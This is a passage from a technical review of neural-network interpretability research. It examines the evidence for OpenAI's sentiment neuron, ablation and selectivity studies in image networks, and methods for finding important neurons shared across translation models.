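All 4,096 units together scored only 0.58 points higher on IMDB than the one neuron. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that "almost all information the model retains" about sentiment was in that neuron. OpenAI stated this more firmly in its announcement, describing a neuron "which contains almost all of the sentiment signal".

According to the course notebook *lesson5 nlp*, the IMDB collection has 50,000 reviews, of which 25,000 are for training. That leaves 25,000 for testing. The neuron misclassified about 1,925 of these and the full set of units about 1,780, so the 0.58-point difference is about 145 reviews. Adding a weighted sum of the other 4,095 units to the neuron's value therefore helps little, at least for telling clearly positive film reviews from clearly negative ones.

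A small gap in accuracy between one neuron and the full set of units shows that the other units add little, but they could still hold nearly all of the same information. Suppose a network had two identical neurons, each of which classified 92% of reviews correctly. Using both would still give 92%. Because the gap would be zero, either neuron would seem to contain all the information, yet deleting just one would lose nothing. The length units in the 2016 translation study overlapped in much this way.

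Measuring how much information about sentiment the other neurons carry requires removing the sentiment neuron and training a new classifier on the rest. Radford and colleagues did not report doing this. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) did it in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, and their classifier still labeled 91.77% of IMDB reviews correctly.

The gap also depends on the test. On the Treebank's short sentences, Donnelly and Roegiest scored 88.52% with the neuron alone and 91.76% with every unit, a gap of more than three points. The other units may help more on single sentences because a sentence may express an opinion only once and indirectly, while a long review usually repeats it several times.

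Both IMDB scores come from simple classifiers, so neither would reflect information that a weighted sum cannot extract. The 0.58-point difference between them is good evidence that the neuron is an excellent summary of a review's sentiment, but it can't establish that the network keeps sentiment in one place.

### How the neuron's value moves through a review

Radford and colleagues plotted a histogram of the neuron's final value over the IMDB reviews. It had two humps, one mostly of negative reviews and the other mostly of positive ones. Few reviews fell near the middle, so a single threshold works well for classifying sentiment.

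Part of that separation comes from the IMDB collection, which includes only reviews that scored a film 4 or below, or 7 or above, out of 10. Without lukewarm reviews, even a neuron that measured sentiment on a smooth scale might produce two humps. The histogram therefore shows that the neuron separates positive from negative reviews, but not that it has only two states.

Radford et al. also coloured the text of six reviews by the neuron's value after each character, green for positive and red for negative. The value rose and fell with the sentiment of the passage, so they describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment. They drew the six reviews at random from 100 they had chosen for high contrast, so the examples are probably clearer than most.

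OpenAI reported that words such as "best" and "horrendous" caused large shifts in the neuron's value, as did the ends of sentences and phrases. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The network seems to have made its larger adjustment only once the sentence was complete. Chada saw the same pattern in Yelp reviews, usually at the full stop.

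Unlike the toy quotation cell, the sentiment neuron has to combine evidence from many words, and the rest of the network must do most of the interpreting, so the neuron can be wrong about text that a person would find easy. Chada found a negative review that opened with sarcasm, which the neuron registered as positive, and ended by praising a different restaurant. In another review, the neuron's value stayed positive through several plain complaints, and Chada could not identify why.

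### Writing reviews with the neuron fixed

Radford and colleagues also tested whether the sentiment neuron influenced what the model wrote. They had the model write reviews by sampling each character from its predicted probabilities, while they held the neuron's hidden-state value at either +1 or -1 throughout.

The published samples include five generated with the neuron's value at +1 and five with it at -1. Of the positive samples, one began "Best hammock ever!" and another called some trousers "Highly recommended". Of the negative ones, one called a package "A waste of time and money" and another said of a product, "Very disappointed". OpenAI described the neuron as a "direct dial" for sentiment.

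The negative samples were not consistently negative. One starts "Great little item" before complaining that it is hard to attach to a crib. Another begins "great product but no seller" and goes on to call the product broken. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that every negative sample had some negative sentences but that some had positive ones too. They suggest this may be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

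A model trained on mostly favourable reviews will probably write mostly favourable reviews anyway, so the five positive samples are weak evidence that the neuron did anything. The negative samples are stronger evidence because they differ from the model's usual output. Chada tried a similar check in the other direction, starting a review with "I can't" and fixing the neuron at positive. The model continued with "wait to try the other flavors". But Chada also found generated text that did not match the chosen sentiment.

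Nobody scored these samples. Radford and colleagues could have generated a few thousand reviews with the neuron set to +1, set to -1 and left alone, and had people or a separate classifier judge the sentiment of each. That would have measured how often setting the neuron produced the intended sentiment, and whether it made the text less fluent. They say the samples were of high quality for a model that generates text byte by byte.

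The chosen values are also extreme. Because a unit's hidden state is an output gate times a tanh, it can approach but never reach +1 or -1, and in ordinary text it would not stay near either for a whole review. The samples show that the neuron can shift the model's writing towards praise or complaint when fixed at the limit of its range. They don't show how much it contributes at the values it normally takes, or whether other neurons could do the same. Chada fixed another heavily weighted unit, number 801, at -1 and got "This is the greatest movie ever!", but one enthusiastic sample from this model is very weak evidence.

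### Where the method stopped helping

The network's advantage was greatest on short reviews of products and films. On Yelp, which had 598,000 labelled reviews, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using ten thousand times as many improved it by only a little over one percentage point. Radford and colleagues call this a "capacity ceiling". With all the data, their classifier reached 95.22%, compared with 93.66% for a simple word-count method and 95.64% for a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common sequences of up to five words.

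The paper offers three explanations for the network's weaker results on Yelp reviews. First, these reviews discuss hospitality, location and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews. Second, they are long, and a network that reads byte by byte may end up reflecting only the last few sentences. Third, a simple classifier on top of a frozen network can learn only so much, however many labels it gets, while a system trained for the task can keep improving.

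The third explanation fits well with a dominant neuron. If one number carries most of the information about sentiment, a handful of labelled reviews is enough to find it and set a threshold, and the remaining half a million add little. This would explain both the quick start and the early plateau.

The evidence on whether text length affects performance is mixed. OpenAI reported weaker results on long documents and suspected that the network has difficulty retaining information over hundreds or thousands of steps. Chada compared plots of the lengths of Yelp reviews that the neuron classified correctly and incorrectly, and saw no difference by eye. The comparison covered only one dataset, but it suggests that length was not the main reason for the neuron's errors on Yelp.

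Outside reviews, the network had no noticeable advantage over other unsupervised methods at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, or at judging whether the opinions in a standard collection of phrases were positive or negative. The second result is surprising because that task is very close to sentiment analysis. The network scored 88.5% on it, while a supervised system scored 93.3%. The network seems to have learned something closer to "this reviewer is pleased" than to a general idea of positive and negative. "Sentiment neuron" is therefore a rather broad name, since the unit's reported successes were all on reviews.

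Radford and colleagues also tested whether the vectors captured how similar two sentences are in meaning. On SICK, a set of sentence pairs, the predicted similarity correlated with human ratings at 0.792, compared with 0.858 for skip-thought vectors and 0.868 for a supervised network. SICK draws on descriptions of images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", and product reviews rarely discuss such things. The network was better than skip-thought vectors at recognising paraphrases, with 75.0% correct against 73.0%, though another system reached 77.4%.

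The model also failed to set a record on the Treebank's finer grades, which distinguish strong from mild opinions. Radford and colleagues found this confusing, since it had done so well when the same sentences were labeled only positive or negative.

### Why one neuron?

Radford and colleagues call it an open question why their model represented sentiment so precisely and in such a readable form. Their first guess is that sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of reviews. After the letters "terri", for example, a "b" is more likely than an "f" if the reviewer is angry. Sentiment stays useful for prediction until the review ends, so training favors retaining it. This explains why the network learned to represent sentiment at all, but not why it used a single neuron, since a representation spread across many neurons would serve prediction just as well.

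Radford and colleagues also compare the neuron to the cells that Karpathy and colleagues found for quotations and line position, calling it "just a scaled up example of the same phenomena". The comparison is reasonable, since a single number that persists for a while can also sum up sentiment, but it doesn't explain the similarity.

The guess most relevant to the single neuron is that an LSTM may encourage local codes because each unit has its own gates. Radford and colleagues didn't test this. They compared the multiplicative LSTM with a plain one only on how well each predicted text, and both have such gates, so the comparison couldn't isolate their effect.

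OpenAI went further and said the phenomenon was probably "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict what comes next. At the time, this claim rested on one trained model, although a later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* reports a second, whose best unit scored 92.42% on IMDB. Chada proposed a more informative experiment, training models on other kinds of text, such as news on several topics, to see whether topic neurons appeared. If concepts get neurons because they are useful for prediction, changing the corpus should change which concepts get one.

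Finally, they point out that other models also have a few coordinates that matter a great deal for particular tasks. They cite *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which studied word vectors, lists of 50 numbers that each represent one word. Li and colleagues trained networks to predict properties such as part of speech from these vectors, then set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much worse the predictions became. With one widely used set of vectors, coordinate 31 dominated almost every task. Its size was related to how common a word is, which is useful information for many tasks.

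When Li and colleagues removed coordinate 31 and retrained the networks, coordinate 26 became dominant. When they removed both, the networks spread their reliance over most of the remaining coordinates, and accuracy did not drop. So one coordinate had dominated each network even though the others held enough information to replace it. The same could be true of a neuron with a very large weight in a sentiment classifier.

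## The sentiment neuron re-examined, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI's report of the sentiment neuron was based on one trained network, so an obvious check was to train the network again. Nvidia did this as part of an effort to "reproduce, analyze, and scale" the original work, published as the code repository *sentiment discovery*. Donnelly and Roegiest, at Kira Systems in Toronto, also trained their own copy. Each team found one unit that strongly predicted sentiment, but with the opposite sign to OpenAI's, so high values indicated negative sentiment.

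The change of sign is unimportant. Reversing the sign of every weight that feeds one unit's candidate g also reverses the sign of the unit's memory and hidden state. If the weights applied to that hidden state are reversed too, the network makes exactly the same predictions as before. Training starts from random weights, so either sign is equally likely.

No similar transformation can turn one sentiment neuron into a blend of several, because the gates and the tanh act on each unit separately. Finding a dominant unit in each retrained network is therefore evidence that this design, trained on these reviews, tends to produce one.

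### How much training it takes

Puri and colleagues at Nvidia trained the 4,096-unit network many times while searching for faster training settings. They scored each run on how well it predicted Amazon reviews and on how well a classifier using all its units judged sentiment. These are some of the runs, from best to worst at prediction:

| Bits per character | Treebank (% correct) | IMDB (% correct) |
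|---|---|---|
| 1.090 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| 1.132 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| 1.218 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| 1.254 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| 1.380 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| 1.476 | 65.4 | 67.3 |

The networks that predicted reviews better also got better sentiment scores, and most of the gain came before prediction was very good. A larger network of 8,192 units reached 1.038 bits per character and 93.8% on the Treebank. The correlation fits the guess that networks learn sentiment because it helps them predict reviews, but poor training settings could also have harmed prediction and sentiment scores independently. The sentiment scores use every unit, so they don't show when a single neuron became dominant.

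In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, Denk (2018) looked directly for a single sentiment unit in plain LSTMs trained on 0.2 million, 2 million and 20 million Amazon reviews. No such unit formed with 0.2 million reviews. More reviews and more units both helped, while the length of the training sequences hardly mattered. One network with 2,048 units, trained on 20 million reviews, developed a sentiment unit, so the multiplicative design is not essential. Denk's networks were weaker than OpenAI's overall, scoring about 87% on the Treebank with all units.

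Denk also tried other kinds of text, much as Chada had suggested. In preliminary tests on 23,220 emails, one unit separated spam from ordinary mail with 87% accuracy, against 91% for all units together. In separating happy song lyrics from sad ones, one unit reached 61% and all units together 62%. Denk concluded that no mood unit had formed, even though this gap was smaller than the one for spam. The small gap is weak evidence of a mood unit because the whole layer predicted mood so poorly that a single unit could easily come close to it.

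### Classifying reviews without the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest then tested how much worse a classifier would perform without the sentiment neuron. They ran reviews through OpenAI's released network and trained classifiers on its final cell state. One used all 4,096 values, another used all but the sentiment neuron's, and a third used only the sentiment neuron's.

| Test | All units (% correct) | Neuron deleted (% correct) | Neuron alone (% correct) |
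|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews of products | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

On all four tests, the other 4,095 units together scored higher than the sentiment neuron alone. Deleting the neuron lowered scores by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three tests and did not change the Treebank score. The network clearly stores a lot of information about sentiment outside that neuron.

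OpenAI's claim about "almost all information" is therefore wrong if it means that little information exists outside the neuron. The neuron alone still comes within 0.82 points of the whole layer on IMDB and within about three points on the three sets of short texts.

Donnelly and Roegiest go further and suggest that the neuron may make classification worse on the Treebank, but the evidence is very thin. The Treebank's standard test set has 1,821 sentences, and the scores correspond to 1,671 correct answers with the neuron and 1,673 without it. A difference of two sentences could easily be due to chance.

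They also removed each of the 4,096 neurons in turn and trained a new classifier each time. The best of these reached 92.15% accuracy, classifying about seven more sentences correctly than the classifier trained with every neuron present. The neuron removed in that case predicted sentiment barely better than chance by itself. With so many attempts, a few will look good by luck. Removing several of these apparently harmful neurons together brought no substantial improvement.

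When a classifier was trained on each neuron separately, some neurons rivalled the sentiment neuron and many predicted sentiment poorly. The L1 penalty in OpenAI's original classifier may have hidden these rivals.

### One strong neuron or a hundred weak ones

Donnelly and Roegiest next trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 neurons drawn at random. The scores formed roughly a bell curve, with the sentiment neuron's 88.52% in the lower tail, so a random set usually beat the sentiment neuron. The sentiment neuron's presence in some of the sets can't explain this, since a random set has only a 2.4% chance of including it.

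It may seem that the sentiment neuron can't be very special if 100 random neurons can beat it. But many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose a neuron's value varies from review to review with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of +d for positive reviews and -d for negative ones. With the threshold at zero, the accuracies are:

one neuron: Φ(d)

the sum of n neurons: Φ(√n × d)

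- Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average.
- d is the strength of each neuron's signal, in standard deviations from the threshold.
- n is the number of neurons.

Summing the outputs of n neurons multiplies the signal by n but the random variation by only √n, so the ratio of signal to variation, d, grows by a factor of √n. A single neuron with 88.5% accuracy has a d of 1.2. To match it, 100 neurons need a d of only 0.12 each, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54.8%, too close to chance for any of them to attract attention.

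The calculation assumes that the neurons' errors are independent once we know whether a review is positive or negative. The Treebank results show that they are not, because 4,095 neurons with independent errors and a d of 0.12 would together be right almost every time, while the real ones reached 91.87% accuracy. A correlation of about 0.027 between the errors of every pair of neurons fits both results, and each neuron would then need to be right about 59% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because a trained classifier weights its inputs instead of adding them equally, and it is difficult to fit thousands of weights to a few thousand sentences.

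Units are likely to share errors. If the network treats a sarcastic sentence as sincere, the mistake will affect many units at once, and averaging them will not remove it.

The sentiment neuron is still unusual because it is about as informative as 100 randomly chosen neurons and needs only a threshold, while the random sets needed 100 weights fitted to thousands of labelled sentences.

### Adding "Wonderful" to a review

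Radford and colleagues had suspected that their network's final state mostly reflected the last few sentences of a long document. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding either "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example without changing the labels. Their classifiers used every unit's final value. For comparison, they trained others on each unit's average value over the whole text.

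| Test and added text | Final values (% correct) | Average values (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank, nothing added | 91.76 | 88.03 |
| Treebank, "Wonderful" | 52.17 | 89.13 |
| Treebank, "Terrible" | 72.16 | 89.02 |
| IMDB, nothing added | 92.28 | 92.82 |
| IMDB, one positive word | 91.16 | 92.87 |
| IMDB, ten positive words | 50.30 | 89.73 |

With "Wonderful" added at the end of the text, the classifier that used final values was right about half the time on the Treebank. One added word had little effect on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten words had an effect similar to that of one word on the Treebank. The averages barely changed in most cases because one word contributes little to an average over a whole text.

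A classifier that reads the network's state only at the end is therefore easy to fool. This is weaker evidence against the sentiment neuron itself, because the test used all 4,096 units and doesn't show how far that neuron moved compared with the rest. A running estimate of local sentiment should also rise at "Wonderful". A person might reasonably change their mind about a one-sentence review that ends with "Terrible", but the test counts that as an error.

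Donnelly and Roegiest also found more neurons with large classifier weights when they used average values than when they used final values, so how dominant the sentiment neuron looks depends partly on which values the classifier uses. Using both together gave 93.86% on IMDB, better than either kind alone.

### Deleting a feature and ablating a neuron

The most important limit on these results is that Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's input. The language model still ran with the neuron intact.

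At every character, the sentiment neuron's previous hidden value feeds into the gates and candidate values of all 4,096 units, so some of the other units may carry information about sentiment only because they received it from the sentiment neuron. Deleting the neuron's final value from the classifier's inputs does not remove that information from the other units.

The scores in the table therefore have at least two possible explanations. The network might compute sentiment separately in many units, in which case removing one would hardly matter. Or it might collect sentiment in one neuron and pass it to the rest, in which case removing that neuron while the model runs could do serious damage. The classifier results fit both explanations. They show that the information is redundant at the end of the text, but they can't show that the model doesn't use the neuron. When OpenAI fixed the neuron's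 value, the model's samples shifted towards praise or complaint, which is evidence that the running model does use it.

A direct test would hold the neuron at zero, or at its average value, for every character of a set of reviews. If the model depends on the neuron, its predictions should get worse, especially where the next letters depend on the reviewer's opinion. Training a new classifier on the other units of this altered model would then separate the two possibilities. If accuracy fell well below 91.87%, much of the sentiment in those units must have come from the missing neuron. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest report such a test. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reports one for grammatical number, in which removing either of two units from a running model reduced its accuracy to about chance on the harder sentences.

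### Selective units in image networks

Image-recognition researchers had been removing units from running networks, and their results also made the sentiment neuron look less important. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) named it among several well-known examples of selective units and asked whether such units matter more to a network than others.

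They studied networks that sort images into classes, such as handwritten digits or kinds of object, and gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (a - b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, while a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

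They then fixed each unit at zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. A correlation of 1 would mean that more selective units always mattered more. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was -0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no clear relationship.

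In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. As more units were removed, these networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones. Donnelly and Roegiest cite the work as evidence that relying on interpretable neurons may be a sign of overfitting, or memorising the training data instead of learning a general rule. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which measured reliance on small numbers of units, interpretable or not.

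Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading". They also noted that they had measured selectivity for the classes a network was trained to name, and that other features might behave differently. Sentiment is one of those other features, since OpenAI's network was trained only to predict bytes.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

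Both results can be true because overall accuracy averages over 365 equally common classes. If removing a unit made one class completely unrecognisable and left the rest unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 points. Removing a unit that helped slightly with every class could easily lower it more. Zhou and colleagues looked instead at the worst-affected class and found that removing more selective units did more harm. In the last convolutional layer, for more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

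With 365 classes, the drop in the worst-affected one may be partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by removing random directions, each a combination of many units, and found less damage to individual classes. The units therefore have a special role in these networks. But few classes depended on one unit alone. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mix, with some units important for most classes, some for only a few and some for none.

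The same question applies to the sentiment neuron. A net change of two sentences on the Treebank could mean that only two classifications changed, or that 40 sentences became misclassified and 42 became correctly classified. If the neuron has a special role in, for example, reviews whose sentiment changes halfway through, total accuracy would probably not show it.

### Training networks to be less selective

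Removing a unit tests a network that has already learned to work with that unit, and another unit that carries the same information can hide its importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by changing how selective units became during training. They added the average selectivity of all units to the training loss, with a multiplier that could discourage or encourage selectivity.

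In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of object photographs, discouraging selectivity lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy did not fall back to 51.6% until average selectivity reached 0.12. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the mildest setting, and a strong setting lowered it to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

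Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had merely moved their selectivity from single units to directions across several units. They searched each layer for the most selective direction they could find. Selectivity along these directions also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks had mostly learned a different solution rather than spreading the old one across several units.

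This is strong evidence that image networks don't need to develop very selective units, but an ordinary network may still depend on the ones it does develop. Leavitt and Morcos also limit their conclusion to image classifiers.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found a possible reason why training produces so many selective units if they are unnecessary. They studied a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data, then fell again in the early and middle layers. Discouraging selectivity from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but waiting until the fifth pass to discourage it made little difference. They suggest that selective units serve as a crude shortcut early in training,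 and that many of those in a finished network are left over from that stage.

In the last group of layers, by contrast, selectivity stayed high, and removing the most selective units did more damage throughout training than removing random ones.

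## Finding important neurons in translation models, 2018 to 2019

The search for the sentiment neuron depended on labelled reviews, and such a search can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) looked for important neurons without labels. They trained many translation models independently and reasoned that neurons that appeared in similar form in several models probably mattered for translation.

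The idea of matching neurons across networks came from image recognition. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the same design on the same photographs, each from different random starting weights. For every neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, while for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. A neuron without a counterpart may still carry information that both networks have. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six neurons to represent faces while another uses five, leaving one of the six without a counterpart.

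### Eighteen models and four rankings

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents, all with English input. Three models translated into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and the other three only copied the English sentence. Within each group of three, the researchers trained each model on a different set of 500,000 sentences. Each model had a two-layer LSTM encoder and decoder with 500 units per layer, joined by attention, and the researchers studied the top layer of the encoder. Because all 18 models took English input, the researchers could run the same test sentences through them and compare any two neurons word by word.

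Two of their rankings use the correlation between pairs of neurons:

MaxCorr(i) = max over m and j of |ρ(i, j)|

MinCorr(i) = min over m of (max over j of |ρ(i, j)|)

- i is the neuron to be ranked.
- m is any of the other models.
- j is any neuron in model m.
- ρ(i, j) is the correlation between the activations of i and j over the words of the test sentences.

The vertical bars remove the correlation's sign, which is arbitrary, as the retrained sentiment neurons showed. Suppose neuron A's best matches in two other models have correlations of 0.9 and 0.2, and neuron B's have 0.7 and 0.6. Maximum correlation ranks A higher because one good counterpart is enough, while minimum correlation ranks B higher because it requires a reasonable counterpart in every model.

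Another method uses linear regression to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in another model, and ranks neurons with smaller errors higher. A neuron can rank high even if no single neuron in the other model resembles it, as long as that model has the same information spread over many neurons.

The remaining method, from *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), ranks directions instead of neurons. For each model, it keeps enough of the directions along which activations vary most to account for 99% of the variance, and discards the rest, which are mostly noise. It then finds the two weighted combinations of these directions, one from each model, that correlate most strongly, then the next-best pair, and so on.

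Raghu and colleagues kept only the top 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer in an image network and lost almost no accuracy. Keeping the 100 neurons most important to the top 20 directions worked less well than keeping the 20 directions themselves, so the useful directions each combined several neurons.

### Erasing neurons from the top and the bottom

A neuron could recur in many models without being important. Neurons that count words, for example, seem to form even in networks where the count has no obvious use. Bau and colleagues therefore tested their rankings by erasing neurons. They ran the encoder, set the chosen neurons to zero at every word, and had the decoder translate from the result. They measured the loss in translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches reference translations.

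In an English-Spanish model, erasing the top 50 of the 500 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 reduced it by only 2 or 3. The results were similar for all three neuron rankings. With SVCCA, erasing the top five directions lowered BLEU by 15 points. Erasing from the top also did more harm than erasing from the bottom in the other language pairs.

This is a more direct test than Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion of the sentiment neuron, because the model's own decoder had to translate without the erased neurons. But the encoder still ran with them intact, so the loss in BLEU measures how much the decoder depends on these neurons, and could understate how much the whole model depends on them.

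Setting neurons to zero could also overstate their importance, because zero is not always a neutral value. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper by the same six researchers, shows a neuron that is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Fixing this neuron at zero gives every word the value that normally marks the middle of a sentence.

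Dalvi and colleagues also tested whether high variance could explain why neurons that match well across models are more harmful to erase. They ranked neurons within a single model by variance and by distance from the mean. These rankings shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the maximum-correlation ranking, and erasing neurons in those orders did less damage. In their models, which had about 2,000 encoder neurons, erasing the top 50 by maximum correlation (2.5% of the neurons) again lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

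Training several models is expensive, so Bau and colleagues also compared a finished model with copies of itself saved earlier in training. Of the top 50 neurons this method found, 34 were also in the top 50 from the comparison across separate models for an English-Spanish model, and 33 were for an English-Arabic model. Neurons that recur across models therefore tend to stay stable late in training.

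Researchers have since used the same approach on transformers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) added a baseline that the translation study lacked. Among thousands of candidates, even an unremarkable neuron will have a fairly close match, so they also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtracted the best of those correlations. In one medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that zeroing the roughly 5% of neurons that passed this test in smaller models changed the predictions far more than zeroing the neurons that failed it. They describe the second group as all the remaining neurons. Because that group is much larger, the small effect of removing it is surprisingly strong evidence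 that shared neurons matter more.

### Position and particular words

To see what the top neurons responded to, Bau and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's variance was explained by a word's position in the sentence, and how much by the word itself. In an English-Spanish model, position explained 92% of the variance of neuron 464, and the word only 10%. For neuron 260, which responded to words such as "and" and "or", position explained under 1% and the word 94%.

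The four methods favoured different kinds of neuron. This table sorts each method's top ten for that model by whether position or the word accounted for more than half of the variance:

| Ranking | Position | Particular words | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum correlation | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Regression | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA (directions) | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Regression and SVCCA, which combine many neurons, mostly found information about particular words. Bau and colleagues infer that models often spread this information over several neurons, while position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent. But 13 of the top 20 neurons by minimum correlation tracked position, even though one neuron could in principle count words. The encoder apparently stores position many times, perhaps in slightly different forms, so a neuron that is easy to interpret can still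 be one of many that carry the same information.

Maximum correlation produced the most varied list. Its top 20 included a neuron for plural nouns, one for adjectives and several that marked the boundaries of noun phrases. Neuron 269 was positive for "islands", "activities" and "measures" and negative for "states", "principles" and "aspects". These nouns have no gender in English, but their usual Spanish translations are feminine in the first group and masculine in the second. The English encoder had evidently learned a distinction that was needed only for the Spanish output.

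Another neuron responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, probably because United Nations documents contain many numbered paragraphs. Few researchers would have thought to create labels for this pattern, which is a good argument for a method that works without labels.

### Parenthesis neurons

Bau and colleagues used labels afterwards to check what individual neurons had learned. For parentheses, they fitted one bell curve to a neuron's values on words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets, and another to its values on all other words. They then assigned each word to the group whose curve made the neuron's value more likely, and scored the result by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

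The best parenthesis neuron in each of the 15 translation models scored between 0.35 and 0.81. In one English-Russian model, the best scored 0.81 and the second-best only 0.15. In 11 of the 15 models, the best parenthesis neuron was among the top 25 by maximum correlation. So a ranking made without labels had placed neurons much like the quotation cells that Karpathy and colleagues found by eye near the top.

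But training didn't always produce a clear parenthesis neuron. In one English-French model, the two best neurons scored 0.35 and 0.33, and in one English-Arabic model they scored 0.45 and 0.41. These models had the same design as the others and learned from the same kind of text, so whether a property gets its own neuron seems to depend partly on chance. The comparison covered only single neurons, so even where one stood out, a group of weaker neurons might have predicted parentheses just as well.

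### A tense neuron and its counterparts

Tense is a more interesting case because it affects the meaning of a sentence. In an English-Arabic model, Bau and colleagues found a neuron that was positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "commemorate", and negative for past-tense verbs such as "published" and "disbursed". Its F1 for predicting tense was 0.66. They had reported 0.56 in their 2018 preprint for what appears to be the same neuron.

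The models built each word's input vector from its letters, so the neuron might simply have responded to endings such as "-ed" and "-s". Some of its errors suggest that it partly did, since it was weakly positive for the nouns "videos" and "punishments". It was negative for "held", a past form without the usual ending, which Bau and colleagues take as a sign that it also used context. That evidence is weak, because a network can learn from the word alone that "held" is a past form. A verb such as "put", which looks the same in both tenses, would be a better test.

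They then found the neuron in each other model that correlated most strongly with this one, and measured how well it predicted tense:

| Target language | Correlation with the tense neuron | F1 for tense |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (the two other models) | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.43, 0.62 |
| Spanish | 0.56, -0.36, -0.22 | 0.59, 0.46, 0.26 |
| French | 0.48, -0.58, -0.69 | 0.46, 0.61, 0.60 |
| Russian | -0.39, 0.29, -0.50 | 0.54, 0.08, 0.52 |
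| Chinese | -0.51, -0.18, -0.30 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.28 |
| English (copying) | -0.03, -0.19, -0.33 | 0, 0, 0.51 |

Of the 14 counterparts in translation models, 13 were among the ten best neurons for tense in their own model, and seven of them ranked first. This is good evidence that translation models tend to develop neurons for tense. But the neurons were only loosely alike. The two most strongly correlated neurons, at 0.69, shared less than half of their variance.

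In two of the three copying models, the neuron most similar to the Arabic model's tense neuron did not predict tense at all. A copying model can reproduce "supported" letter by letter without identifying it as a past form, while a translation model has to choose a verb form in the other language. Bau and colleagues conclude that tense emerges in real translation models but not in copying ones. However, the third copying model had a tense neuron with an F1 of 0.51, higher than those of several translation models. The other two may also have tense neurons, since the results cover only the neuron in each model most similar to the Arabic one.

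Bau and colleagues suggest that the correlations for Chinese may have been somewhat low because Chinese verbs do not change form for tense. The absolute values of the correlations average 0.33 for Chinese and 0.38 for Spanish, but with three models for each language, the difference could easily be chance.

### Ranking neurons with a classifier

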